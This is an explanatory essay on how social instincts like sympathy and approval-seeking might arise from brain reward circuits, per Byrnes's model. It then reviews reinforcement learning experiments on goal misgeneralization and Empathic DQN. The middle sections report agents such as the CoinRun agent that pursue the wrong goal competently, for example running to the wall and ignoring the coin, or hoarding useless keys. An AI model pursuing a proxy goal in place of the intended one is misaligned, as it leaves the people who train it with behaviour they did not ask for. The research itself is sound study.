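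The same applies to interoception, the sense of the body's own state. When people pay attention to their bodies, their concepts of feelings have to match what their bodies are doing. When their attention is elsewhere, something else, such as a character in a novel, can activate those concepts.

The other half of the third ingredient is control over how fast a predictor learns. For example, a predictor of physiological arousal (a faster heartbeat and a body getting ready to act) could take concepts of bodily feelings as inputs, and innate circuitry could set its learning rate to zero unless the person is paying attention to their own body. The predictor would then learn which concept goes with real arousal, much as a probe finds a concept in an artificial network. If it also learned while the person was reading about a furious hero, the concept of rage would be active while the body was fairly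 calm, and the connection between rage and arousal would weaken.

### Zoe, the stressful boss

The fourth ingredient is a brief reading of what another person feels. The 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains it with an imaginary boss, Zoe, who bullies an employee. Two predictors in the employee's brain both forecast his own arousal, but from different inputs.

One predictor uses what he sees. Conversations with Zoe are usually stressful, so this predictor learns to forecast arousal whenever she seems to be coming to talk to him, whatever her mood.

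The other predictor uses his concepts of bodily feelings, and learns only while he is paying attention to his own body. It learns that he is stressed when he feels stressed. Innate circuitry needs a predictor to learn this because the concepts in the learned model have no labels to show which one means stress.

Now Zoe walks in looking stressed herself. The social attention reflex turns the employee's attention towards her and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own body. His concepts of feelings no longer have to match his own state, so they match what he sees instead. He knows from experience how stressed people look and sound, so the concept of stress becomes active and the second predictor responds to it. Because the reflex is active when this happens, innate circuitry treats the response as information about Zoe.

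| Who arrives | Forecast from what he sees | Forecast from concepts of feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe, cheerful | High | Low |
| Zoe, stressed | High | High |
| A kind colleague, stressed | Low | High |

The 2026 revision drops this pair of predictors from the example and focuses on the one that uses concepts of feelings, though Byrnes still thinks the brain can have several predictors of the same signal.

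Byrnes says the employee's reading of Zoe may be no more than a learned association between her and stress, so he doesn't have to imagine being her. The reading also covers only feelings. If he realises that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his innate circuitry can't use that information, because it has signals for arousal, pain and temperature but none for saxophones. Byrnes therefore predicts that social instincts respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.

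On this account, a person's reactions to others depend on how their own feelings work. The offender who had been frightened but didn't find it unpleasant would have only a weak link between his concept of fear and displeasure, so he could recognise that his victims were afraid without his innate circuitry producing a negative response. The prisoners in Decety's experiment responded normally when they imagined their own pain, so the fault in their case would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in the social attention reflex.

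### Friend or enemy

Knowing that someone is unhappy doesn't make a person care. Byrnes therefore adds an innate signal that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. A friend's apparent pleasure produces a reward, and their displeasure a penalty. For an enemy the signs reverse, which produces spite and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune).

The strength of the reaction depends on how much arousal the other person causes, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how much is at stake. A simple version of the rule is

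R = a × f × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1, f is the friend-or-enemy signal, also from −1 to 1, and a is the observer's arousal. Suppose a neighbour, a boss and a rival all look equally unhappy, with p = −0.5. The neighbour and the boss both count as friends (f = 0.6), but the boss causes more arousal (a = 1.5 against 0.5). The neighbour's unhappiness then produces a penalty of 0.15 and the boss's a penalty of 0.45. The rival, with f = −0.6 and a = 1, produces a reward of 0.3. Byrnes doubts that the real relationship is just multiplication, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

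He mostly leaves open what sets the friend-or-enemy signal. It might move towards "friend" when thoughts of a person coincide with good things, such as getting food when hungry. Who counts as a friend would then depend largely on learning.

Nobody has found this signal in the brain. The nearest evidence comes from mice. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa et al., 2017) describes a small part of the medial hypothalamus as a key structure for driving aggression. However, the cells that start an attack may not be the ones that make an enemy's pain feel good. Byrnes could not find clear evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to hurt rats they dislike, rather than using fixed patterns of threat and attack.

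### Wanting to be liked

Byrnes thinks the same circuit is enough to make people want approval. The social attention reflex is especially strong when someone makes eye contact with us, turns to face us or calls out to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. If Zoe smiles as she looks up at the employee, the reward arrives while he is thinking that Zoe is pleased with him, so he comes to want her to be pleased with him.

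This is a possible answer to Sutskever's question about how evolution made people care about their standing with others. It also fills a gap in Marblestone's account, which didn't specify the innate cues for status. On Byrnes's account, the brain doesn't need such cues. It only needs to detect another person's attention and read whether that person seems pleased.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

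| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person is not thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward: I want my friends to think well of me | Sympathy reward: I want my friends to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies | Schadenfreude reward: I want my enemies to suffer |

Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the desire for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, even though he proposes that one circuit drives both. He explains this by differences in what sets off the reflex. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to a distant voice would mostly learn to want approval. Someone who notices every voice but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming would learn relatively more sympathy, and Byrnes suggests that this describes many autistic people. He also predicts that people with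 generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked. The prediction is worth checking, because otherwise the explanation could fit almost any mixture of sympathy and desire for approval.

Byrnes used to think people most wanted approval from those they admired. He now thinks the desire for someone's approval depends on how much arousal that person causes, though admiration and arousal often go together. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but barely cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

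### Looking away from suffering

The sympathy reward depends on how a friend seems to be doing, so a person can stop the unpleasant feeling by helping the friend or, often much more easily, by thinking about something else. Byrnes therefore asks why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is the approval reward, because it is pleasant to imagine other people admiring one's compassion. Anxiety can also keep a person's attention on something unpleasant, and love or a liking for company may keep people close to a suffering friend.

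People can also avoid the feeling while still looking at the sufferer. They might focus on a deformity instead of the face, which would not trigger the social attention reflex. They might come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes thinks people are motivated to do all of these things, and that this contributes to dehumanisation. People can also make the opposite mistake, such as by worrying about the welfare of teddy bears.

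Relieving a friend's suffering often leaves people feeling better than they did before they knew about it. The sympathy reward should only bring them back to normal, so Byrnes attributes the extra good feeling to the approval reward. The two rewards can also conflict. If a harmless antidepressant existed, sympathy alone would favour slipping it into an unhappy friend's drink, but the desire for approval usually stops people from wanting to do this.

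Byrnes also uses the theory to explain why someone who helps a little gets more blame than someone who never got involved. A person's behavior around suffering shows how much sympathy they feel, which is useful to know when choosing friends, but someone who was abroad at the time has given no such evidence.

All of this fits everyday experience, but Byrnes also used that experience to build the theory. The theory allows several ways for sympathy to fail and several more for it to persist, so almost any reaction to a suffering friend would be consistent with it.

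### Would empathy arise by default?

Millidge argues that because an animal experiences only a tiny fraction of the situations it could be in, its brain has to estimate the reward in the others from features they share with familiar ones. Many of those features are the same whether the animal is doing something itself or watching another animal do it. Keeping separate copies of every concept for self and others would take about twice the storage and experience. So a predictor trained on the animal's own pain should also respond to another's.

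If so, nearly all mammals should feel some empathy, and feel it more strongly towards individuals more similar to themselves. Millidge also cites a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups initially responded to suffering on either side, then suppressed their response to the other side's suffering. Millidge interprets this as automatic empathy followed by learned control. But Byrnes's circuit could produce the same sequence if it detected the person's feelings before applying the friend-or-enemy signal.

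Millidge thinks an AI system with a learned reward predictor might acquire some concern for people in the same way, if it represented their states much as it represented its own. He presents this as a starting point that training could strengthen, not as a secure solution.

In the comments, Byrnes objected that the response would not last. Suppose a brain has learned to predict a reward from eating chocolate. At first it may also predict one when someone else eats chocolate, but no taste follows. The resulting error trains the predictor to tell the two cases apart.

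In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes accepts that a person's learned model uses some of the same features for eating tofu and for watching a friend eat it, and that this overlap lasts. He denies that the overlap alone would keep people caring about each other. He compares the two situations to tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, but only until the first bite, and adults can like one and dislike the other. Byrnes argues that it is just as easy to distinguish eating tofu oneself from watching a friend eat it.

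### Unlearning another person's pain

The learning rule from the spider example can show both the initial response and its loss. Suppose the learned model has a "pain" feature, which is active when anyone is hurt, including the observer, and a "someone else" feature, which is active only when another person is hurt. The innate signal r is 1 when the observer's own body is in pain and 0 otherwise. After the observer has been hurt many times, the weights have settled at 1 for "pain" and 0 for "someone else". The learning rate is 0.5.

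| Event | r | Forecast, learning always on | Weights afterwards (pain, someone else) | Forecast, learning off for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another's pain | 0 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Own pain | 1 | 0.5 | (0.75, −0.5) | 1 |
| Another's pain | 0 | 0.25 | (0.63, −0.63) | 1 |
| Own pain | 1 | 0.63 | (0.81, −0.63) | 1 |
| Another's pain | 0 | 0.19 | (0.72, −0.72) | 1 |

The predictor responds fully to another person's pain the first time, as Millidge expects. If learning is always on, the response drops to 0.25 the second time and 0.19 the third. The weights settle at 1 and −1, and the predictor then outputs 1 for the observer's own pain and 0 for anyone else's. If innate circuitry switches learning off whenever the observer's attention is on another person, the weights stay at 1 and 0, and the response does not fade.

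The predictor can separate the two cases only because one of its inputs differs between them. Without the "someone else" feature, alternating between the two kinds of pain would move the weight on "pain" back and forth between about 0.33 and 0.67. The observer would underestimate their own pain but still respond to other people's. This problem could arise in Byrnes's circuit, because the predictor that reads Zoe's stress receives only concepts of feelings. Switching off that predictor's learning would keep it accurate about the employee's own body and responsive to Zoe.

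The reward signal also has to last when its trigger is out of sight. Byrnes describes someone who sees a large spider and closes their eyes. If innate circuitry penalised only the sight of the spider, the person would feel better at once and learn that an unseen spider is harmless. If the circuitry also responds to a predictor that recognises the thought of a spider, the penalty continues, and later learning has no error to correct. In the same way, a friend's suffering could stay unpleasant when the friend is far away.

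A response can also last if learning is slowed rather than switched off. People still cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach, and Byrnes suggests that the brain learns very little from this kind of false alarm. He would accept 50 unnecessary cringes to avoid one serious injury. If the learning rate for false alarms in the example were 0.01, the response to another's pain would take about 34 exposures to halve. But Byrnes doesn't think this explains why people make sacrifices for each other. He guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide when to cringe, so those judgements should be much harder to confuse.

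One reader suggested that other people's distress often has consequences for the observer, especially for a child who depends on its parents. If another person's pain led to an average signal of 0.3, the forecast for it would settle around 0.3 instead of 0. Byrnes replied that such concern would disappear once it stopped being useful, as other childhood habits do. He added that adolescents often show little interest in their parents' welfare even while they still depend on them.

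Millidge answered the chocolate objection by saying that people do lose some of their empathy with age and become desensitised to things they see repeatedly. Where empathy lasts, he thinks other mechanisms use the initial response. For instance, one might detect whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and return a reward or a penalty accordingly. He suggests that evolution and learning could build more complicated emotions from the shared features.

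This is close to the circuit that Byrnes published in 2024, so the main disagreement is about how much of the response would remain without the extra mechanism. The arithmetic supports Byrnes if the predictor gets feedback and can distinguish self from other. It doesn't show that the brain works the way he proposes, since a very low learning rate for false alarms would also preserve much of the response.

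### Which parts have neural evidence

Yu and colleagues found neurons in the superior colliculus of macaques that respond to faces. This is some direct evidence for the innate detectors, even if the signal reaches those neurons through the visual cortex. Byrnes isn't certain that the detectors he proposes are in the colliculus, and mentions a neighbouring structure as an alternative.

Brain scans offer a fairly direct test of the reading step. Byrnes's predictor learns from a person's own feelings and responds to someone else's, so a classifier trained on scans of people in pain should also work on scans of people watching others in pain. The results conflict. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, concluded that the brain represents the two kinds of pain in separable patterns. But *Can the neural representation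 of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants felt heat on the hand and looked at pictures of hands, some of them in pain. A classifier trained on heat pain could recognise the painful pictures from activity in the right insula, and one trained on the pictures could recognise heat pain.

*Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* tested the reverse direction across the whole brain. A brain pattern trained on responses to other people's pain distinguished participants' own high and low heat pain with 94 percent accuracy. This supports some overlap between the two, but Byrnes's circuit needs a predictor trained on a person's own feelings to work on someone else's.

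*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) reports that some researchers think the overlap reflects general arousal or unpleasantness rather than pain itself. That would undermine the idea that people share each other's pain, but it would be much less of a problem for Byrnes's proposal, because his circuit mainly needs to detect arousal and displeasure.

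Two other kinds of evidence point to some overlap. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, found that naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, had shared effects on people's own pain and their empathy for another's. Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, recorded from electrodes in the human insula. Activity there was related to how intense participants thought another person's pain was.

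The response to other people's pain can also fade. In *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects. An fMRI Study*, activity in parts of the insula and cingulate fell as participants repeatedly saw someone in pain, although they kept rating the pain as equally strong. This supports Millidge's point about desensitisation and fits Byrnes's view that people can still understand another's pain after their reaction to it has weakened. But brain responses weaken for many things people see repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that prediction errors caused the change.

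None of these experiments tested whether innate circuitry interrupts a person's attention to their own body when someone else appears, or whether it stops a predictor from learning at that moment. Both steps and the friend-or-enemy signal are conjecture. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, and fairly comfortable with his account of attention and of reading feelings. He is least sure of the specific circuits for sympathy and approval, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which cells produce the reflex or which chemicals carry its effects, though he mentions acetylcholine and serotonin as candidates.

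### How to test the circuit

Byrnes suggests looking for the social attention reflex by starting with a known innate detector, such as one for faces, and tracing where its signals go. Each destination would be a candidate. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would make the search easier, and he thinks one could be available within years.

Researchers could then silence the candidate cells in an animal while it watched a companion in distress. If Byrnes is right, the animal should immediately react less to the companion but still react normally to its own pain. Researchers would also need to check that the animal still noticed the companion, since an animal that had stopped looking would react less whether or not Byrnes is right.

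Testing the learning rate would require a more selective experiment that left the reading intact but prevented the reflex from switching learning off. The animal's response to its companion's distress should then fade over repeated exposures, as in the table. If the response lasted as long as usual, something other than a pause in learning would have to be protecting it.

Researchers could test the attention step in people who already have electrodes in the insula for medical reasons. They could vary the temperature of a warm pad on the participant's skin and measure how closely insula activity followed it. When someone made eye contact with the participant, the activity should follow the temperature less closely for a fraction of a second, and it should reflect how the other person seemed to feel. Any distraction might weaken the link to temperature, so the experiment would also need an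 equally distracting event that didn't involve a person.

The two-lever experiment with rats could help test the friend-or-enemy signal. If Byrnes's circuit is correct, activating the right "enemy" cells during the test would lead rats to prefer the lever that shocks their neighbour. Activating cells that only drive attacks might make a rat lunge at its neighbour, but would give it no reason to prefer either lever.

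## Reinforcement learners: one reward, several learned goals

Byrnes's sympathy circuit needs innate circuitry that sends different signals to different predictors. Most artificial reinforcement learners are much simpler. After each move, a program such as a video game sends the agent a single number as its reward, and training adjusts the agent's neural network to increase the total reward. Researchers know exactly what the agent is rewarded for. They can train hundreds of agents on the same reward and then test what each one pursues, which nobody could do with children or voles.

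### How one number trains a network

In most of the experiments below, a network turns the pixels of the screen into a list of features. Two smaller parts then use that list. The actor gives each possible move a probability, and the critic predicts future reward.

Let V be the critic's forecast, r the reward that follows a move, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error after a move is

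δ = r + γV(next screen) − V(current screen)

A positive error means the move turned out better than the critic had forecast. Training then raises the forecast for the current screen and makes the move more likely. When the error is negative, training does the opposite.

Suppose a coin is worth 10, γ is 0.9, all forecasts start at zero and each update halves the error. When the agent first reaches the coin, the error on the last screen is 10, so the forecast for that screen rises to 5. On the next run, the screen before it has an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although no reward has arrived yet, and its forecast rises to 2.25. Over many runs, the forecasts spread back to the start of the level. The usual training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), combines errors from many steps and limits how far one update can change the actor (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025, *Impoola*).

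The critic closely resembles one of Byrnes's predictors. In the network from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a weighted sum of 512 features, the same calculation as w·x in the spider example. The spider rule changes only the weights in that sum, but in a deep agent the error also passes back through the earlier layers and changes the features. Byrnes's predictor uses concepts that the learned model already has, whereas this network develops whatever features help it forecast reward or choose moves. If it can earn the reward without distinguishing coins from walls, it may never develop a feature for coins.

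Brains also have many innate signals, while a standard agent has one reward. Extra signals would clarify the goal only if some of them came at different times. If a taste, a sound and a touch all arrived at the end of the same corridor, each would be as consistent with the goal of reaching the end of the corridor as with the goal of getting food.

A third difference is that PPO uses the critic only during training. Afterwards the actor chooses moves without it, whereas in Byrnes's account the predictors' forecasts make a plan attractive at the moment of choice. Some other agents, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), are closer to the brain in this respect because they forecast the reward for each possible move and pick the move with the highest forecast.

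### The coin at the end of the level

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed just by memorising a route.

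Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for each coin. When the coin was then moved to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The experiment was the first clear demonstration of the problem in deep reinforcement learning.

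An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so a success rate near 60 percent can be almost entirely accidental. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

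When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. More variety in the coin's position helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level could later find coins anywhere in it.

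A similar problem in a maze took more variety to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept heading for that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. When they instead trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Perhaps going to the corner first added few steps, since the cheese was never far from it.

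Agents can also learn to pursue something that is only useful as a means to reward. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in a corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

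### What the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic's reward forecasts on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

However, the critic had learned to value being at the end wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The difference showed when the team let the agent pass through the wall. The critic's forecast peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or turned back, but this one went through in all 114 cases.

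The actor and the critic share most of their network and learned from one reward, yet neither learned the coin as a goal. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly. A brain scan that shows a high forecast of reward could mislead researchers in the same way if another part of the brain chooses the action.

### When the reward leaves the goal open

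In the original CoinRun levels, an agent earns the full reward whether its goal is to reach the coin, reach the wall or move right. The goal it learns therefore depends on which features the network learns most easily.

The spider rule can show how this happens. Suppose a forecaster has one feature for the end wall and one for the coin, and the wall feature is twice as active because the wall is larger. Whenever both are on the screen, the features are (2, 1) and the reward is 1. If the weights start at zero, they settle at 0.4 for the wall and 0.2 for the coin, because the rule changes each weight in proportion to its feature's activity. The wall then contributes 0.8 of the forecast and the coin 0.2. If training also includes coins away from the wall and walls without coins, the weights settle at 0 for the wall and 1 for the coin.

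| On the screen | Forecast, coin always at the wall | Forecast, after varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and coin | 1 | 1 |
| Wall alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| Coin alone | 0.2 | 1 |

This may also explain why 2 percent of levels made such a difference. Once the forecast is right for the ordinary levels, they produce no error and the network stops learning from them. The unusual levels keep producing errors, so their influence grows far out of proportion to their number.

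Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal if too few training levels are "distinguishing". A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the result holds when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. For example, if 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly lowers its average reward by at most 0.01. If training may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can end with that agent.

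The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible. Whether the agent learns it depends on the agent's biases, which the proof leaves out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent earns. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep producing such levels. In theory, an agent trained nearly perfectly this way does nearly as well on any mixture of levels the program could have produced. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind learned the right goal more often than ordinary training, but not always.

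The method works only if designers can create levels that distinguish the possible goals and the reward is correct in those levels. Even then, it removes only the ambiguities that those levels test. If the coins are yellow in every level, moving them around cannot show whether the agent is looking for coins or for yellow things.

### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues tested an ambiguity of this kind by rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze. They then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Like Tinbergen's cardboard gull heads, the test separated features that had always appeared together, in this case colour and shape. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which suggested it had learned to look for the colour.

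*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many trials, the agent could not have chosen the red line because the line was not visible.

They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. Training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent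 of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80 percent of trials as a full preference.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. All the agents had received the same reward, and nearly all were good at the task, but they pursued different things.

The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green one or both. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it will choose the yellow gem instead. If the line is green, the agent can see both objects and may choose the line. The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in the first case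 and shape in the second, although neither preference describes what it learned.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had agents choose between a red line and a green line, and about equal numbers preferred each. These preferences accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channels explain much but not all of the result. Another experiment is harder to explain. The team trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which shows up in only one channel, and expected them to behave alike, but the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem.

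The team also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Exactly one competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who had trained only ten agents would probably have missed this behaviour. The experiments don't show whether such differences come from the starting weights or from the mazes, because the seed changes both.

### Earlier goals affect later ones

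Brown and Young trained 298 agents in mazes containing objects of various colours and shapes. Some agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and others learned two in succession. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals.

The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were correct for about 90 percent of pairs. Training had not required consistent preferences, because each maze had contained only one rewarded object.

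Agents usually preferred shape to colour, but this depended on the shape they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

When agents learned a second goal, they still valued features of the first, even if those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. The spider rule predicts this too, because if "red" already forecasts the reward, little error is left to attach value to a new shape. Psychologists call this blocking, and Brown and Young note that their model of the agents strongly resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in animals.

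Their model used 57 settings, shared by all the agents, to predict preferences from training history. A version that used only the most recent goal did much worse. But a version that left out the order of the two goals did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to matter much less than whether an agent ever learned a goal. They trained only one agent for each history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an agent trained with another seed could sometimes have different preferences.

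### Does the architecture decide?

Hardly any experiments have trained different architectures on the same ambiguous reward and compared the goals they learned. Such a comparison would need many agents of each kind, because even 100 agents with the same architecture can learn different goals.

The closest comparisons measure how well agents cope with changes to a game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on Atari games that they had altered, mostly to make them easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to use its position to judge where the ball is. One altered version keeps that paddle still while the ball moves towards the agent. People improved on 13 of 15 altered games, while the agents' scores usually fell sharply.

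Agents that shared a simple convolutional network, which scans a picture for small patterns, all did badly, whichever training method they used. An agent called IMPALA, with a more elaborate network, did better on average but still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects and their properties and chose moves with decision trees had the smallest overall drop, about 20 percent. Blüml and colleagues concluded that changing the network's architecture matters more than changing the training method. But IMPALA also has its own training method, so its advantage may not come from the network. A lower score also doesn't show what goal an agent was pursuing.

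Trumpp and colleagues better isolated the effect of architecture. The image-processing network from IMPALA preserves information about where each feature appears in the picture. They averaged each feature over the whole picture, which discards most of that information. Across 16 games, their largest network scored 17 percent higher on new levels than the original design, with 35 percent fewer adjustable weights. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the agent. This change might make "go to the top right corner" harder to learn, which could be tested in the maze with the cheese in the corner. It probably wouldn't make that goal impossible to learn, because convolutional networks can pick up some information about position from the edges of a picture.

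Vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer, have been tested even less in reinforcement learners. *MaDi* (2023) replaced a convolutional network with a small transformer in two simulated control tasks, and the agents performed better with distracting video backgrounds. The experiment did not test which of several possible goals the agents had learned.

Image classifiers provide indirect evidence. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks tended to classify the images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Later studies showed that vision transformers rely less on texture than convolutional networks do.

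Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment exaggerated the difference because the texture also covered the background and people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. With texture suppressed, a standard convolutional network kept 80 percent of its accuracy. When they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28 percent, compared with 76 percent for people. The same network trained with modern methods kept 62 percent, and a newer convolutional design kept 65 percent, so most of the improvement came without any change in architecture.

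Two papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on how much transformers use shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the models it tested could use shape to separate an object from its background, across several training methods. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) altered pictures to remove their texture but keep part of the outlines. On these pictures, a transformer kept less of its accuracy than a second convolutional network did, although it should have had an advantage if it relied more on shape.

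In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show why it is risky to apply such findings to reinforcement learners. They trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with residual connections, which let information skip over layers, represented shape most strongly. With three objects in the picture and a different set of questions, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

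Predictions based on Lampinen and colleagues' first result would have been wrong in both maze studies. Langosco and colleagues' agent had residual connections and seemed to go by colour, while Brown and Young's agents had a plain network and went mostly by shape. The objects, colours and picture sizes also differed, so this doesn't show that residual connections make agents go by colour.

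## Artificial agents built to respond to another agent's state

The agents that learned to chase coins and cheese received no reward that depended on another agent's state. To respond to another's state, an agent has to identify the other agent in its input, work out what state that agent is in, and choose its actions partly on that basis. Animals do this with innate circuits and learning, but in most artificial systems so far, programmers did much of it by hand.

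### Swapping places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) wanted to stop agents from causing harm that their reward doesn't cover, such as a cleaning robot vacuuming the cat. They extended the deep Q-network (DQN), which chooses actions by their predicted reward. Empathic DQN has two prediction networks. Q learns only from the agent's own reward, and Q_emp chooses the actions.

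After each move, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other agent have swapped places. Q scores this state as if the agent were really in it, and the program uses the score as an estimate of how well the other agent is doing. Training then moves Q towards y and Q_emp towards y_emp:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a)

y_emp = βy + (1 − β)γ max Q(s′_swap, a)

Here r is the agent's reward, s′ is the next state, s′_swap is that state with the places swapped, and "max" takes the forecast for the best available move a. The selfishness setting β runs from 0, where the agent considers only the other agent, to 1, where it is an ordinary DQN.

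Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 0.5 and the robot earns a reward of 1 whatever it does. It can approach a cat or go around it.

| Move | Forecast for the robot | Forecast from the cat's place | y | y_emp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in on the cat | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5.9 |
| Go round it | 9 | 9 | 9.1 | 8.6 |

An ordinary DQN would close in, while Empathic DQN would go round.

In Bussmann and colleagues' first task, a robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it kept working, up to 500 steps, while a cat wandered at random. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat disappeared, which removed the only danger to the robot. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

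In the second task, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever picked it up, and each further one was worth 0.1 less. Robots with β = 0.5 produced the most equal split, and those with β = 0.25 ended up with less than the human.

A standard DQN also harmed the cat less when the researchers set a penalty of 100 for harming it, but Empathic DQN didn't need anyone to list harm to cats in advance. Its concern for the cat also doesn't fade as Byrnes predicts for empathy that arises by default. Q learns only from what happens to the robot, so it never gets feedback that the cat's injury didn't harm the robot.

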